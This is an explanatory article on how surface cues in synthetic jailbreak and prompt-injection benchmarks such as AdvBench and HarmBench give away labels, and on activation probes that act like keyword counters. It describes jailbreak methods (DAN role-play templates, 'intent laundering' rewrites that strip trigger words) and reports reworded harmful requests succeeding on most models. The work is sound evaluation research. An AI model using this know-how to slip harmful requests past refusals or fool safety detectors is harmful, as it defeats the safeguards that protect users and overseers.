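# Construction artifacts in synthetic jailbreak benchmarks: how keywords, grammar and other surface cues give away the label

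## How a synthetic benchmark can give away its labels

A synthetic jailbreak benchmark is a set of attack texts and harmless texts produced by templates, language models or paid writers to test AI systems. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how often a chat model complies with dangerous requests, or how well a security filter distinguishes attacks from ordinary use. To test a filter, they label each text "attack" or "harmless", and the score should reflect some *intended property*, usually the ability to recognise harmful intent. But if the word "bomb" occurs in every attack and in no harmless text, a program that only searches for that word will score 100%.

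A *construction artifact* is a pattern, introduced when the dataset was built, that predicts the label but is not the property the label is meant to capture. Most artifacts are *surface cues*, features that a program can detect without understanding the text, such as a particular word, sentence form, length or position. A decision rule that relies on surface cues is a *shortcut*, and it works only while those cues correlate with the label.

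### Jailbreaks, injections and two kinds of test

A *jailbreak* is a prompt or conversation meant to make a language model produce content it was trained to refuse for safety reasons. The attacker may wrap the request in a role-play, encode it, or order the model to ignore its rules. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker places in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its user's task. Injection works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw that the US standards agency NIST (2025) compares to the one behind SQL injection attacks on databases. NIST calls injection through content the model reads "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "prompt injection" for any input that overrides a developer's instructions. Many datasets mix jailbreaks and injections under one label.

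Some benchmarks count a chat model's refusals. They usually report the attack success rate, which *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) defines as the average of a judge's scores across prompts. The judge reads the original harmful goal and the model's response, and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it did not. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, uses specialised classifiers as judges, while the similar JailbreakBench uses a language model that gives a safe-or-unsafe verdict. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) warns that such differences make success rates hard to compare.

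Maple and colleagues' own benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, starts from 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards. They sent each prompt to eight open-weight systems twice, once unchanged and once transformed by a jailbreak technique. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, but three of the larger systems gave fewer. Maple and colleagues leave several explanations open, including real robustness and errors by the automatic judge. Another is that a system may refuse because a prompt looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Such a system would presumably also refuse a harmless question transformed in the same way, but this can't be tested with a benchmark made up only of harmful requests.

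The other kind of benchmark scores a *detector*, meaning any system that classifies a text, a conversation or the record of an AI agent's actions as attack or harmless. Shire and Kim (2026) argue in *PIDS-Bench* for testing detectors on their own, because researchers who only count attacks that succeed from end to end cannot tell whether the detector stopped an attack or the model behind it declined, or how much legitimate traffic the detector blocks.

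Detectors vary a great deal in what they can take in:

- A *guard model* is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to act as a detector on the inputs or outputs of another model.
- An *activation probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that learns from a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes the text.
- A *bag-of-words model* sees which words or short word sequences occur, but no wider order. With single words as its features, it cannot distinguish "the guard attacked the thief" from "the thief attacked the guard". TF-IDF, a common weighting for such models, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in the collection.

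A bag-of-words model is useful for auditing a benchmark because it is crude. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses TF-IDF on words and word pairs as a lower bound on how much of the attack signal wording alone reveals. A benchmark's *lexical floor* is the highest score that any bag-of-words model gets on it. A detector must clearly beat this floor before its score is evidence that it detects more than wording.

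*Recall* is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that it flags. *F1* combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged texts that are attacks. These scores all depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold. *AUROC*, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. At a fixed threshold, recall depends only on the attacks, but the other scores depend on which harmless texts the test contains and can change completely with a different set.

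### How cues enter, step by step

Building a synthetic benchmark begins with a list of harms. Zhang and colleagues took 200 "seed goals" from HarmBench, which are plain requests such as "How to build a bomb?". The list determines the subject matter of the attack class, and therefore much of its vocabulary, such as words about weapons, drugs and theft. It can also determine the sentence form. If every entry is a command ("Write a guide to ...") and the harmless texts are mostly questions, the first word of a text is enough to guess its label.

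The next step is to turn each goal into an attack. The simplest method is a template, such as one of the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) texts, which tell a chatbot to play a character without rules. Templates introduce *planted keywords*, words or phrases that the generator's instructions, examples or templates put into one class far more often than the other, by design or by accident. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) found "openai", "dan", "ethical" and "developer" among the most common keywords in a set of jailbreak prompts. These words are typical of prompts that argue with a company's policy, and none of them describes a harm, so a detector that learns them learns to recognize that type of prompt. A template can also lengthen every attack by roughly the same amount and put the harmful request in the same place each time, so length and position can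 also give away the label.

Many newer benchmarks replace the fixed template with a generator prompt, which gives a language model instructions and one or more worked examples for writing the attacks. The output looks more varied, but the model tends to reuse what the examples contained. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) found repeated phrases, early injections and telltale names in their own generated corpus. Instructions also prime paid writers to use particular language, as Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out for crowdsourced data in general in *Competency Problems*.

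Paraphrased attacks can still be easier to detect than attacks from real sources. For two types of attack with few real examples, Shire and Kim had a language model write three paraphrases of each seed. These template-derived rows make up 38.7% of the attacks in their test set. Every detector they trained did better on the template-derived part of the test than on the part from real sources. The best detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model (a mid-sized neural text classifier), reached an F1 of 0.997 on the template-derived part and 0.983 on the other. Shire and Kim attribute the difference to the more uniform wording of the template-derived text.

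The harmless prompts in a benchmark usually come from different sources than the attacks. Of the 16,637 harmless rows in the main corpus of PIDS-Bench, 7,952 come from Stanford Alpaca and 4,961 from ChatBot Instructions, with smaller shares from OpenAssistant and Dolly. These are all general collections of instructions or conversations. The remaining 1,831 rows come from templates built alongside the attack templates. The attacks come from three prompt-injection datasets and the paraphrases. Apart from the template prompts, nobody wrote the harmless texts with the attacks in mind, so the two classes can differ in many ways, including topic, length, formatting, the names that occur, and even the style of the model that rewrote them.

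*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) describes the public injection corpora as mixed in language, length, topic, format and label quality. It reports that simple linear classifiers trained on loosely organised data relied on fragments of "secret", "password" and "confidential", so in effect they detected prompts about sensitive topics. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) observes that when a source dataset is entirely malicious or entirely harmless, anything that identifies the source also gives away the label, even the layout of its prompts.

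The makers then filter the prompts, and in a refusal benchmark they may keep only the attacks that work. One of Zhang and colleagues' selection rules ranks prompts by how many development models each one jailbreaks and keeps the highest-ranked. This raised the average success rate on other models from 53.1% (for a random selection) to 81.8%, but the share of the original goals that still had a prompt in the benchmark fell from 95% to 77.5%. The attacks that survive such a filter may resemble one another more than those in the original pool did. Zhang and colleagues checked their benchmarks for significant bias and found no evidence of it, and the benchmarks had no harmless class, so there was no label to give away. The narrower selection becomes a hazard when someone later combines the surviving prompts with ordinary questions and trains a detector on the combined set.

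Filters on the harmless side can do more damage. Suppose that a reviewer, human or automatic, throws out harmless texts that "look suspicious". Gardner and colleagues model this kind of bias as rejection sampling. Start from data in which a word occurs equally often in both classes, and let the collector discard each harmless text that contains it with probability r. Among the remaining texts with the word, the share of attacks is then

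P(attack | word) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0, the share is one half. If a collector discards three of every four such texts, the share rises to 80%, and if the collector discards them all, the word becomes a perfect signal. Sample size does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias unchanged and makes it easier to learn.

The last step is to split the data into a training part and a test part, normally at random. A random split hides the artifacts introduced in earlier steps, because both parts inherit the same keywords, lengths and source formats, and a shortcut learned from the training part works just as well on the test part. Copies can also end up in both parts. Corll found that 18.6% of one baseline's evaluation data had leaked into its training data. Shire and Kim guard against this by assigning each seed and all its paraphrases to the same part.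 This keeps near-copies out of the test part but doesn't remove a cue shared by the whole attack class.

Under these careful conditions, Shire and Kim's TF-IDF word counter reached an AUROC of 0.994 and an F1 of 0.966 on the held-out test, with a false-positive rate of 5.1%. The fine-tuned DeBERTa model reached 0.998 and 0.988, so there is very little room to improve on word counts alone. Shire and Kim then ran both models on 872 harmless prompts from public corpora that touch on security, system prompts or similar subjects. The word counter flagged 46% of them and DeBERTa 31%. These prompts were chosen for their topic as a stress test, so the rates do not predict how often either detector would err on everyday traffic.

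Even a fixed list of attack patterns, which caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test, flagged 23% of the full set of security-flavoured harmless prompts (the 872 plus 600 that the benchmark's makers wrote). Shire and Kim propose the shortcut explanation for the neural models as a hypothesis, which they have not tested directly. The TF-IDF model leaves little to test because its only inputs are words and word pairs. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that other trained defences also pick up on trigger words and position.

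### Accidental cues and cues that accompany harm

Not all of these cues are mistakes. A request that contains "bomb" is more likely to be dangerous than one that contains "birdhouse", and a sensible person would take note of the word. "DAN" or a fixed text length gives no similar reason to suspect danger.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) defines the difference with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label of a text that has both. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in a text that has neither. An accidental cue, such as the director's name in a film review, is low on both, and replacing the name doesn't change the verdict on the film. A word such as "not" is high on necessity because removing it often reverses the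 meaning, but low on sufficiency because its presence alone doesn't determine the label.

Like "not", the word "bomb" can change the correct label but doesn't determine it by itself. Replacing "bomb" with "birdhouse" in "How do I build a bomb?" makes the request innocent, but a question about the history of the Second World War remains innocent when "bomb" is added. The phrasing of a model's answers can work the same way. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) examined a TF-IDF detector that looks for successful jailbreaks in a model's output. Its strongest features included "start by", "here are" and "you should", and none of the top 50 was a word for a harm. Step-by-step language is associated with compliance because a model that complies often writes instructions, but it also appears in recipes, and some successful jailbreaks lack it.

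Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of understanding, no single feature should carry information about the label. In film reviews, for example, "amazing" usually signals praise. A system meant only to sort reviews should use that word, but a test of whether a machine understands how people express opinions has to remove the advantage, because the machine could otherwise get the right answer without reading the rest of the sentence. By the same reasoning, a working filter may well count "bomb" as evidence, but a benchmark that claims to measure recognition of intent must include enough harmless texts containing "bomb" that the word alone does not determine the label.

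Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this standard is almost impossible to meet. In a toy grammar of three-part sentences, every part becomes uninformative only when several probabilities balance exactly, and the number of such conditions grows with the grammar. Eisenstein would rather focus on cues that predict the label even though changing them would not change it, and argues that only knowledge of the task can identify them. This is a fair point about priorities, since a template's stock phrase should be removed before anybody worries about "bomb". But when a benchmark's makers say it measures intent and its alarming words occur in only one class, the demand of Gardner and colleagues still seems right, at least for the handful of words that account for most of the score.

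The two kinds of cue also need different remedies. For an accidental cue, Joshi and colleagues expect that balancing the data, so that the cue occurs equally often with each label, will stop it from affecting a model's predictions. For a cue that bears on the meaning, models still performed differently with and without the cue after balancing, and erasing it from their internal representations hurt performance significantly. A benchmark maker can delete "DAN", but deleting "bomb" would destroy the attacks, so it is better to write *hard negatives*, harmless examples that share the surface cues of an attack.

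### An invented example with three cues

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly weak cues add up. A benchmark contains equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts. Three cues matter: the text contains a word from a list of alarming words, it opens with a command, and it is longer than the median. Each cue occurs in 80% of attacks and 20% of harmless texts, and the cues are independent of one another within each class.

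A rule that flags every text with a listed word is right for 80% of the attacks and 80% of the harmless texts, so its accuracy is 80%. A majority vote over the three cues flags a text when at least two are present. An attack has all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384, for a total of 0.896. By symmetry, the vote is right equally often for harmless texts, so it reaches 89.6% accuracy without using the meaning of the request. If the number of cues serves as the score, the AUROC is about 0.94. With seven cues of the same strength, a majority vote would be right 96.7% of the time, and a bag-of-words model can use thousands of words. Real cues overlap, however, so each new one adds less than it does here.

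| Rule and data (invented) | Attacks flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed word only | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Vote of three cues | 89.6% | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| Same vote, listed word now in half of each class | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Same vote, every cue now in 80% of both classes | 89.6% | 89.6% | 50% |

The third row shows a partial repair, in which the alarming words are equally common in both classes but sentence form and length still differ. The vote still gets four texts in five right. Its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as chance, only when all three cues are equally common in both classes. Even then it catches 89.6% of the attacks, but it also flags 89.6% of the harmless texts, so recall alone is no evidence that a detector recognises intent.

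Cues that occur in 80% of both classes give the same 50% as cues that occur in 20% of both. But it matters whether the cues are independent of each other within each class. If long texts tended to be commands among the attacks and questions among the harmless texts, length and sentence form together could give away the label even if each cue were equally common in both classes.

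## AdvBench and HarmBench: alarming words and repeated requests

AdvBench and HarmBench are widely used sets of harmful requests. Neither has a harmless class, so there is no lexical floor to compute, but wording can still distort the score. If models refuse these requests because of their alarming words, a low attack success rate is only weak evidence that they would refuse the same goals in calmer language.

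### Two datasets and their original purpose

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built AdvBench to test an automatic attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG searches for text that makes a model comply when added to the end of a request. They wrote 100 harmful statements and 50 harmful instructions by hand, then showed an uncensored language model five of these at a time, chosen at random, and asked it for ten new ones. They report 500 statements and 500 instructions, although later users count 520 instructions. Refusal tests use the instructions.

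The generator drew on the same 50 instructions throughout, so little kept it from repeating requests. Zou and colleagues also wanted requests that most safety-trained models refuse when asked directly, so that they could credit any compliance to the attack. In their tests on 388 instructions, requests without an attack succeeded 1.8% of the time with GPT-3.5, 8.0% with GPT-4 and 0.0% with PaLM-2 and two versions of Claude.

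*HarmBench* came a year later and took more manual work. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies. Several of them then used the summary as a guide to write requests that would violate laws or widely held norms. The benchmark has 510 entries: 110 involve images, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a supporting passage of context, and 200 are short, self-contained requests, which they call "standard". They modelled the standard requests on earlier datasets, including AdvBench.

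They also made several passes to remove or change requests that people might have good reasons to make. Their example is a question about inserting custom DNA into a virus, which many students and researchers could legitimately ask. This filter gives each entry a clear right answer, but it probably also favours requests that state their harmful purpose outright.

Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models. One baseline sent the request unchanged, and they remark that such direct requests "often suggest malicious intent". Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 0% of the standard requests when asked directly and with 34.5% under the GCG attack.

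Later users ran that baseline as a separate test. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, combined five safety benchmarks and ran them on 24 models to standardise safety evaluation. According to AIMS's *HarmBench*, a catalogue entry from a Stanford lab, the HELM leaderboard sends the 400 text requests without any attack and grades the replies with its own classifier. The catalogue lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated.

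Public comparisons of AI companies use these scores. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists HarmBench scores from 0.40 for Grok-4 to 0.98 for GPT-5, where 1 is the maximum. Every listed model scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests, so most of the difference between the companies' average scores comes from HarmBench.

### Triggering cues

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) audits AdvBench and the standard part of HarmBench. It defines a *triggering cue* as a word or phrase with overtly negative or sensitive connotations that is meant to set off a model's safety mechanisms. Some cues, such as "bomb", are inherently negative. Others, such as "immigrants" and "charity", are negative only in context, as in a request to harm immigrants or defraud a charity. The record of how AdvBench was built doesn't fully support the phrase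 "meant to", because its makers selected for requests that models refuse but don't describe choosing words to provoke refusals.

Golchin and Wetter looked for the cues by drawing word clouds of the 40 most frequent sequences of one to three words in each dataset. They first removed function words, punctuation and common instruction words such as "write", "create" and "provide". A word cloud shows which expressions dominate but not their exact counts. Removing the instruction words also hides a regularity in sentence form. All 15 instructions that Zou and colleagues print as examples open with a command, four of them with "create".

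In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) found the word "bomb" in 24 of AdvBench's 520 instructions (4.6%) and in seven of the 783 harmful requests in their own set (0.9%).

Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers hide their purpose, craft their requests carefully and produce text unlike what a model has seen before, and that heavy use of cues undermines all three properties. This is plausible for a skilled attacker, but some people who want to misuse a chatbot presumably just ask. The only outside material in their text analysis is a set of mathematics problems, so their claim that the datasets are unrealistic rests on their definition of a real attack, not on a comparison with recorded attacks.

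### Repeated requests

Two of the "bomb" entries in AdvBench are identical except that one begins with "Write" and the other with "Create". To measure this repetition, Golchin and Wetter used a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of texts within a dataset. A value of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, which normally indicates very similar content.

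For comparison, they used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They drew one random sample from it the size of AdvBench and another the size of the HarmBench subset, because the number of texts affects the similarity scores. They conclude that the overuse of cues leads to substantial duplication.

GSM8K is an imperfect baseline, however. Its problems describe varied situations, while safety requests share a subject and a grammatical form, so we would expect them to be somewhat more alike even without careless copying. A set of harmless commands on one broad subject would have been a closer comparison.

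The count of near-duplicates does not depend on that choice. Golchin and Wetter treated texts with a similarity above 0.9 as duplicates and kept one from each group at random. This left 207 of AdvBench's 520 instructions, so about 60% were redundant. They kept all 200 from HarmBench's standard part. At this threshold, only AdvBench has a duplication problem, although the audit criticises both datasets for their cues.

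Mazeika and colleagues had already counted only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench, after merging requests that ask for the same behaviour in different words. Whether 207 or 58 is the better figure depends on the use. Different phrasings of one request help show how wording affects a model, but they add little to a test of how many kinds of harm it refuses to help with.

Repetition makes a score look more precise than it is. If a model always gives the same verdict on duplicates and its success rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±4 percentage points with 520 independent requests, ±7 with 207, and ±13 with 58. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, warn that common safety datasets, with 100 to 500 prompts, are too small for reliable comparisons even when every prompt is counted as distinct. Golchin and Wetter add that a small sample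 from one of these datasets may contain several versions of one request, which makes a method that handles that request well look better than it is.

### Refusals without the cues

Golchin and Wetter removed the cues from the requests, which they say kept their malicious intent. The average share of successful requests across ten models then rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on AdvBench and from 10.55% to 79.10% on HarmBench. They conclude that the refusals are largely due to the cues, and that the datasets therefore make models look safer than they are.

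That conclusion holds only if the rewritten requests are as harmful as the originals. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers. With each answer, Golchin and Wetter gave it a description of the original intent and told it to give a safer rating if the rewriting had lost that intent. They also counted an answer to a rewritten request as a success only if it was practical in the real world, a condition they did not apply to the originals. Both rules should lower the second figure, but they work only if GPT-5.1 detects when its own rewriting has lost or weakened the intent.

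Three human experts checked the judge on 100 answers. It agreed with their majority verdict on safety 90% of the time (95% confidence interval 83% to 95%). Pairs of experts agreed only 82% of the time, and Golchin and Wetter take this as evidence that the judge is reliable. The comparison somewhat favors the judge, because a majority verdict of three experts is less erratic than one expert's. If each expert is independently right 90% of the time, two of them will agree in 82% of cases, and a fourth, equally good expert would match the majority in about 88%, close to the judge's 90%.

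Golchin and Wetter also report that one verdict was much more common than the other in this sample. This makes high raw agreement easier to reach, since a judge that always gave the common verdict would also agree often. The experts rated answers but did not compare each original request with its rewritten version, which would have directly tested whether severity stayed the same.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that judges that agree more with humans are not necessarily more robust to irrelevant features of an answer. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changes to an answer, such as to its style, raised the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. By contrast, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that the evaluation methods then in use significantly overstated jailbreak success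 compared with human judgement. Rewritten requests are likely to draw differently worded answers, so the judge's error rate may differ before and after the rewriting.

Even so, the jump is too large to be explained by judging errors of the size seen in the human check. If the disagreement rate were 17%, the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, and every disagreement were a false alarm, about 70% of the rewritten AdvBench requests would still have succeeded, compared with fewer than 4% of the originals.

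The harder problem is that rewording a request can make a model more likely to comply for reasons unrelated to alarming words. Zou and colleagues saw this in 2023, when one of them spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which their attack had failed against GPT-3.5 and got the model to comply with nearly all of them. Some of the successful rewordings changed only the request's neutral opening. The prompts also contained an adversarial string, so the result doesn't apply directly to requests without one, but it shows that a model's answer can depend on wording that isn't alarming.

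Golchin and Wetter's rewriting changed the structure of the requests as well as their vocabulary, and they also present it as a jailbreak technique. Their before-and-after comparison therefore measures the combined effect of these changes. To isolate the effect of the alarming words, an experimenter would have to rewrite the requests just as thoroughly while keeping those words. If models still refused that version, and refusals dropped sharply only when the words were removed, the words would be the cause of the refusals.

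Familiarity is another possible explanation. As Maple and colleagues point out, the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks publish their prompts. Developers may have trained their models on these requests or close copies, in which case any thorough rewording would make the requests less familiar. Familiarity can't fully explain the refusals, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 refused more than nine in ten AdvBench requests in the paper that introduced the dataset, but it could still explain part of the drop in newer models. The audit found a similar jump on Souly and colleagues' dataset, StrongREJECT, from 3.54% to 88.06%, after excluding 25 requests taken from AdvBench. The effect therefore extends beyond the two datasets on which Golchin and Wetter developed their method, but StrongREJECT is also public, so familiarity may contribute there too.

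Golchin and Wetter also suggest that companies' internal safety tests and training probably rely on similar cues. They infer this because a method based on public datasets worked on every model they tried. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they did not examine any company's private tests or training data.

### What a refusal score can show

A model that refused the original requests, with their alarming words and openly harmful aims, still did what its developers wanted. The direct test can also expose a weak safeguard. In the audit, the version of Grok 4 tested gave unsafe answers to 36% of the original HarmBench requests.

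A good score is harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for the fewest unsafe answers to the original requests in both datasets, with 0% on AdvBench and 0.5% on HarmBench. After the requests were rewritten, it had the highest attack success rate of the ten models on AdvBench and the second highest on HarmBench. Whatever the causes, its refusals of the original requests did not predict its responses to the rewritten ones. A high score on AdvBench or HarmBench with unchanged requests is evidence that a model refuses bluntly worded requests. Neither dataset contains the hard negatives needed to tell whether the model responds to a request's purpose or its wording.

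## Activation probes that a word counter can match

Activation probes seem to test more directly than refusals do whether a model recognises harm, because they classify the model's activations before it answers.

### How a probe learns

To train a probe, a researcher runs prompts labelled malicious or harmless through a language model whose weights stay fixed. At a chosen layer, and often at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the prompt, the researcher records the activations as a list of numbers, h. A simple probe then computes

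p(malicious) = σ(w · h + b),

where w holds one weight for each number, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, until prompts labelled malicious score high and the others score low. As *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) points out, a TF-IDF classifier with logistic regression is the same kind of model, with word counts in place of activations.

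Researchers often interpret the two models' scores very differently. According to the survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), work on safety probes builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores concepts such as harmfulness as directions in its activation space. If that is right, w should point roughly along the harmfulness direction, and near-perfect scores on held-out prompts look like confirmation. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) argues that a probe captures "latent intent" when it uses only activations from before the model generates any text. This rules out cues in the answer, but the activations also carry information about the prompt's words and phrasing, and training gives weight to whatever separates the labels.

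*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that activation probes detect harmful intent. Its probes, trained on 100 AdvBench requests and 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions, reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 across twelve small models on a test that included harmful requests from two datasets absent from training. They worked equally well on versions of the models with refusal disabled, so they were not just predicting a refusal.

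Llorente-Saguer also found that a classifier could predict the label with an AUROC above 0.99 by checking only whether a prompt ended with a punctuation mark. Every AdvBench prompt in the study did, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. Llorente-Saguer removed the marks before training, but the two sources still differed in other ways, such as topic and vocabulary.

### Word counts on the same data

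In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the intent reading directly on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They first posted the paper in September 2025 and published it in the *Findings* of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. Their probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. It used the last token's activations in the last layer.

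The malicious prompts came from seven datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The harmless ones came from the instruction collections Alpaca and Dolly and from two sets of factual questions. Wang and colleagues took at most 500 prompts from each dataset, combined one malicious set with one harmless set, and held out 20% for testing. Accuracy consistently exceeded 98%.

They then trained Naive Bayes classifiers on the same splits. These classifiers count *n-grams*, sequences of n consecutive words, estimate how much more common each one is in malicious prompts than in harmless ones, and combine the estimates as if the n-grams occurred independently. With single words and word pairs, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% on most combinations of datasets. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports similar results on other data, where TF-IDF reached an AUROC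 of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak detection.

When n-gram classifiers score this high, near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the probes detect intent. But the comparison doesn't show that the probes rely on the same words as the n-gram classifiers. Two classifiers that are each right on 99% of the prompts must agree on at least 98% of them, whatever features they use.

### The loss on new data

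Probes that had learned a stable concept of harm should also work on datasets they weren't trained on. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and one of two malicious sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three other datasets. Accuracy was 79% to 95% on the harmless Dolly prompts, but only 0% to 31% on HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% on AdvBench.

Each of these test sets contains a single class, so accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench is recall, and accuracy on Dolly is the share of harmless prompts that the probe classified as harmless. The probes classified most of the new prompts as harmless, whatever their class. In principle, the alarm threshold alone could explain this. A probe can score every attack above every harmless prompt and still miss all the attacks if the new data shift all its scores below the threshold.

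The probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions, however, probably ranked prompts poorly as well. With six of the seven models, they flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless prompts. They may have learned to associate questions with harm, because ForbiddenQuestions consists largely of questions and Alpaca largely of commands. Such probes would tend to miss HarmBench's requests, which are mostly commands, and to flag the many questions in Dolly.

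Llorente-Saguer's probes transferred much better, with a mean AUROC of 0.961 in separating HarmBench from Alpaca. AUROC ignores the threshold, which may account for part of the gap between the two studies. The training data also differed. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mainly of commands, so anything a probe learned about form from AdvBench would still apply to HarmBench. Leave-one-dataset-out tests, described in a later section, measure this kind of loss over many more sources.

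### Harmless requests in the form of harmful ones

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o "clean" the malicious prompts by replacing dangerous terms with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The cleaned prompts should be classified as harmless, but the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them as malicious, so accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%.

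GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing their sentence patterns but keeping their harmless content. Most of the false alarms disappeared. The figures below are for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca with three of the models.

| Test prompts | Harmful request? | Original sentence pattern? | Flagged as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AdvBench | Yes | Yes | Nearly all |
| Cleaned | No | Yes | 74–79% |
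| Cleaned, then paraphrased | No | No | 0.2–17% |
| Harmful, but paraphrased | Yes | No | Not tested |

The second row isolates the effect of removing the harm, and the difference between the second and third rows isolates the effect of changing the pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend heavily on instruction patterns (the structure and phrasing typical of the malicious sets). The experiment does show that removing the harm usually didn't change the probes' classification.

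The comparison has no fourth row for paraphrased harmful requests, though. The case for pattern learning would be much stronger if the probes let those requests through, but if they flagged them, they must be using something besides the pattern. The probes may have passed the paraphrases that were tested because they treat unfamiliar text as harmless by default, as they mostly did with new datasets.

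The probe may also have raised false alarms because it memorized training prompts. With one model, it flagged 75.5% of the cleaned HarmBench prompts. That is 151 of the dataset's 200 prompts, but it would be 30.2 prompts in a 40-prompt test portion, so the cleaned set seems to include altered copies of prompts that the probe saw in training with the label "malicious". A probe that had memorized those prompts could flag the altered copies even if it had learned no general pattern. Testing only cleaned versions of held-out prompts would rule this out.

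To test the second kind of cue, trigger words, Wang and colleagues ran the probes on the safe half of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Together with the cleaning test, which changed the words but kept the pattern, this result suggests that the probes used both kinds of cue, although XSTest prompts differ from the training data in more than their vocabulary.

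The choice of layer and classifier made little difference. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, already reached 94% to 98% on familiar data. Logistic regression and a small neural network failed on the cleaned prompts much as the support vector machine did.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts from four of the original datasets were safe, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of them. They infer that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. They may well be right, but they report these answers for the original prompts, where word counts also do well. Asking the same question about the cleaned prompts would have tested the models' understanding better.

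### When removing words reverses the ranking

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper on the 2026 site of the machine-learning conference ICML, tests probes more directly by deleting the cues. Its abstract reports that probes had near-perfect scores across datasets, but that removing highly predictive words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10 on several language models. The paper concludes that the probes work as sophisticated keyword counters.

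An AUROC of 0.10 is far below the roughly 0.5 expected from a probe that has lost all useful information. The altered prompts still differed systematically by class, but the probes ranked them in the wrong order, so reversing the probes' scores would give an AUROC above 0.90.

Suppose that a probe's score is the number of alarming words in a prompt, that every attack has three, and that every harmless prompt has one. The probe's AUROC is 1.0. Deleting the alarming words from both classes makes every score zero and lowers the AUROC to 0.5. Deleting them only from the attacks lowers it to 0, because every harmless prompt then outscores every attack.

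Uneven deletion is therefore one plausible cause, and there are others:

- Replacement words or gaps in the altered attacks may resemble the harmless training prompts more than the real harmless test prompts do.
- Deletion shortens attacks more than harmless prompts if the attacks contain more of the listed words, and the probe may associate short prompts with the harmless class.
- The experimenter may have selected test prompts that word counts misjudge. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) built a set of harmful prompts by repeatedly keeping the half that a TF-IDF classifier separated least well from harmless ones. Its aim was to make the two classes indistinguishable by vocabulary, but a filter of this kind can go too far and leave attacks that look more harmless than the harmless prompts.

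The abstract doesn't settle the matter, because it names no models or datasets and doesn't explain how the researchers chose the words, whether they removed them from both classes, or what they replaced them with.

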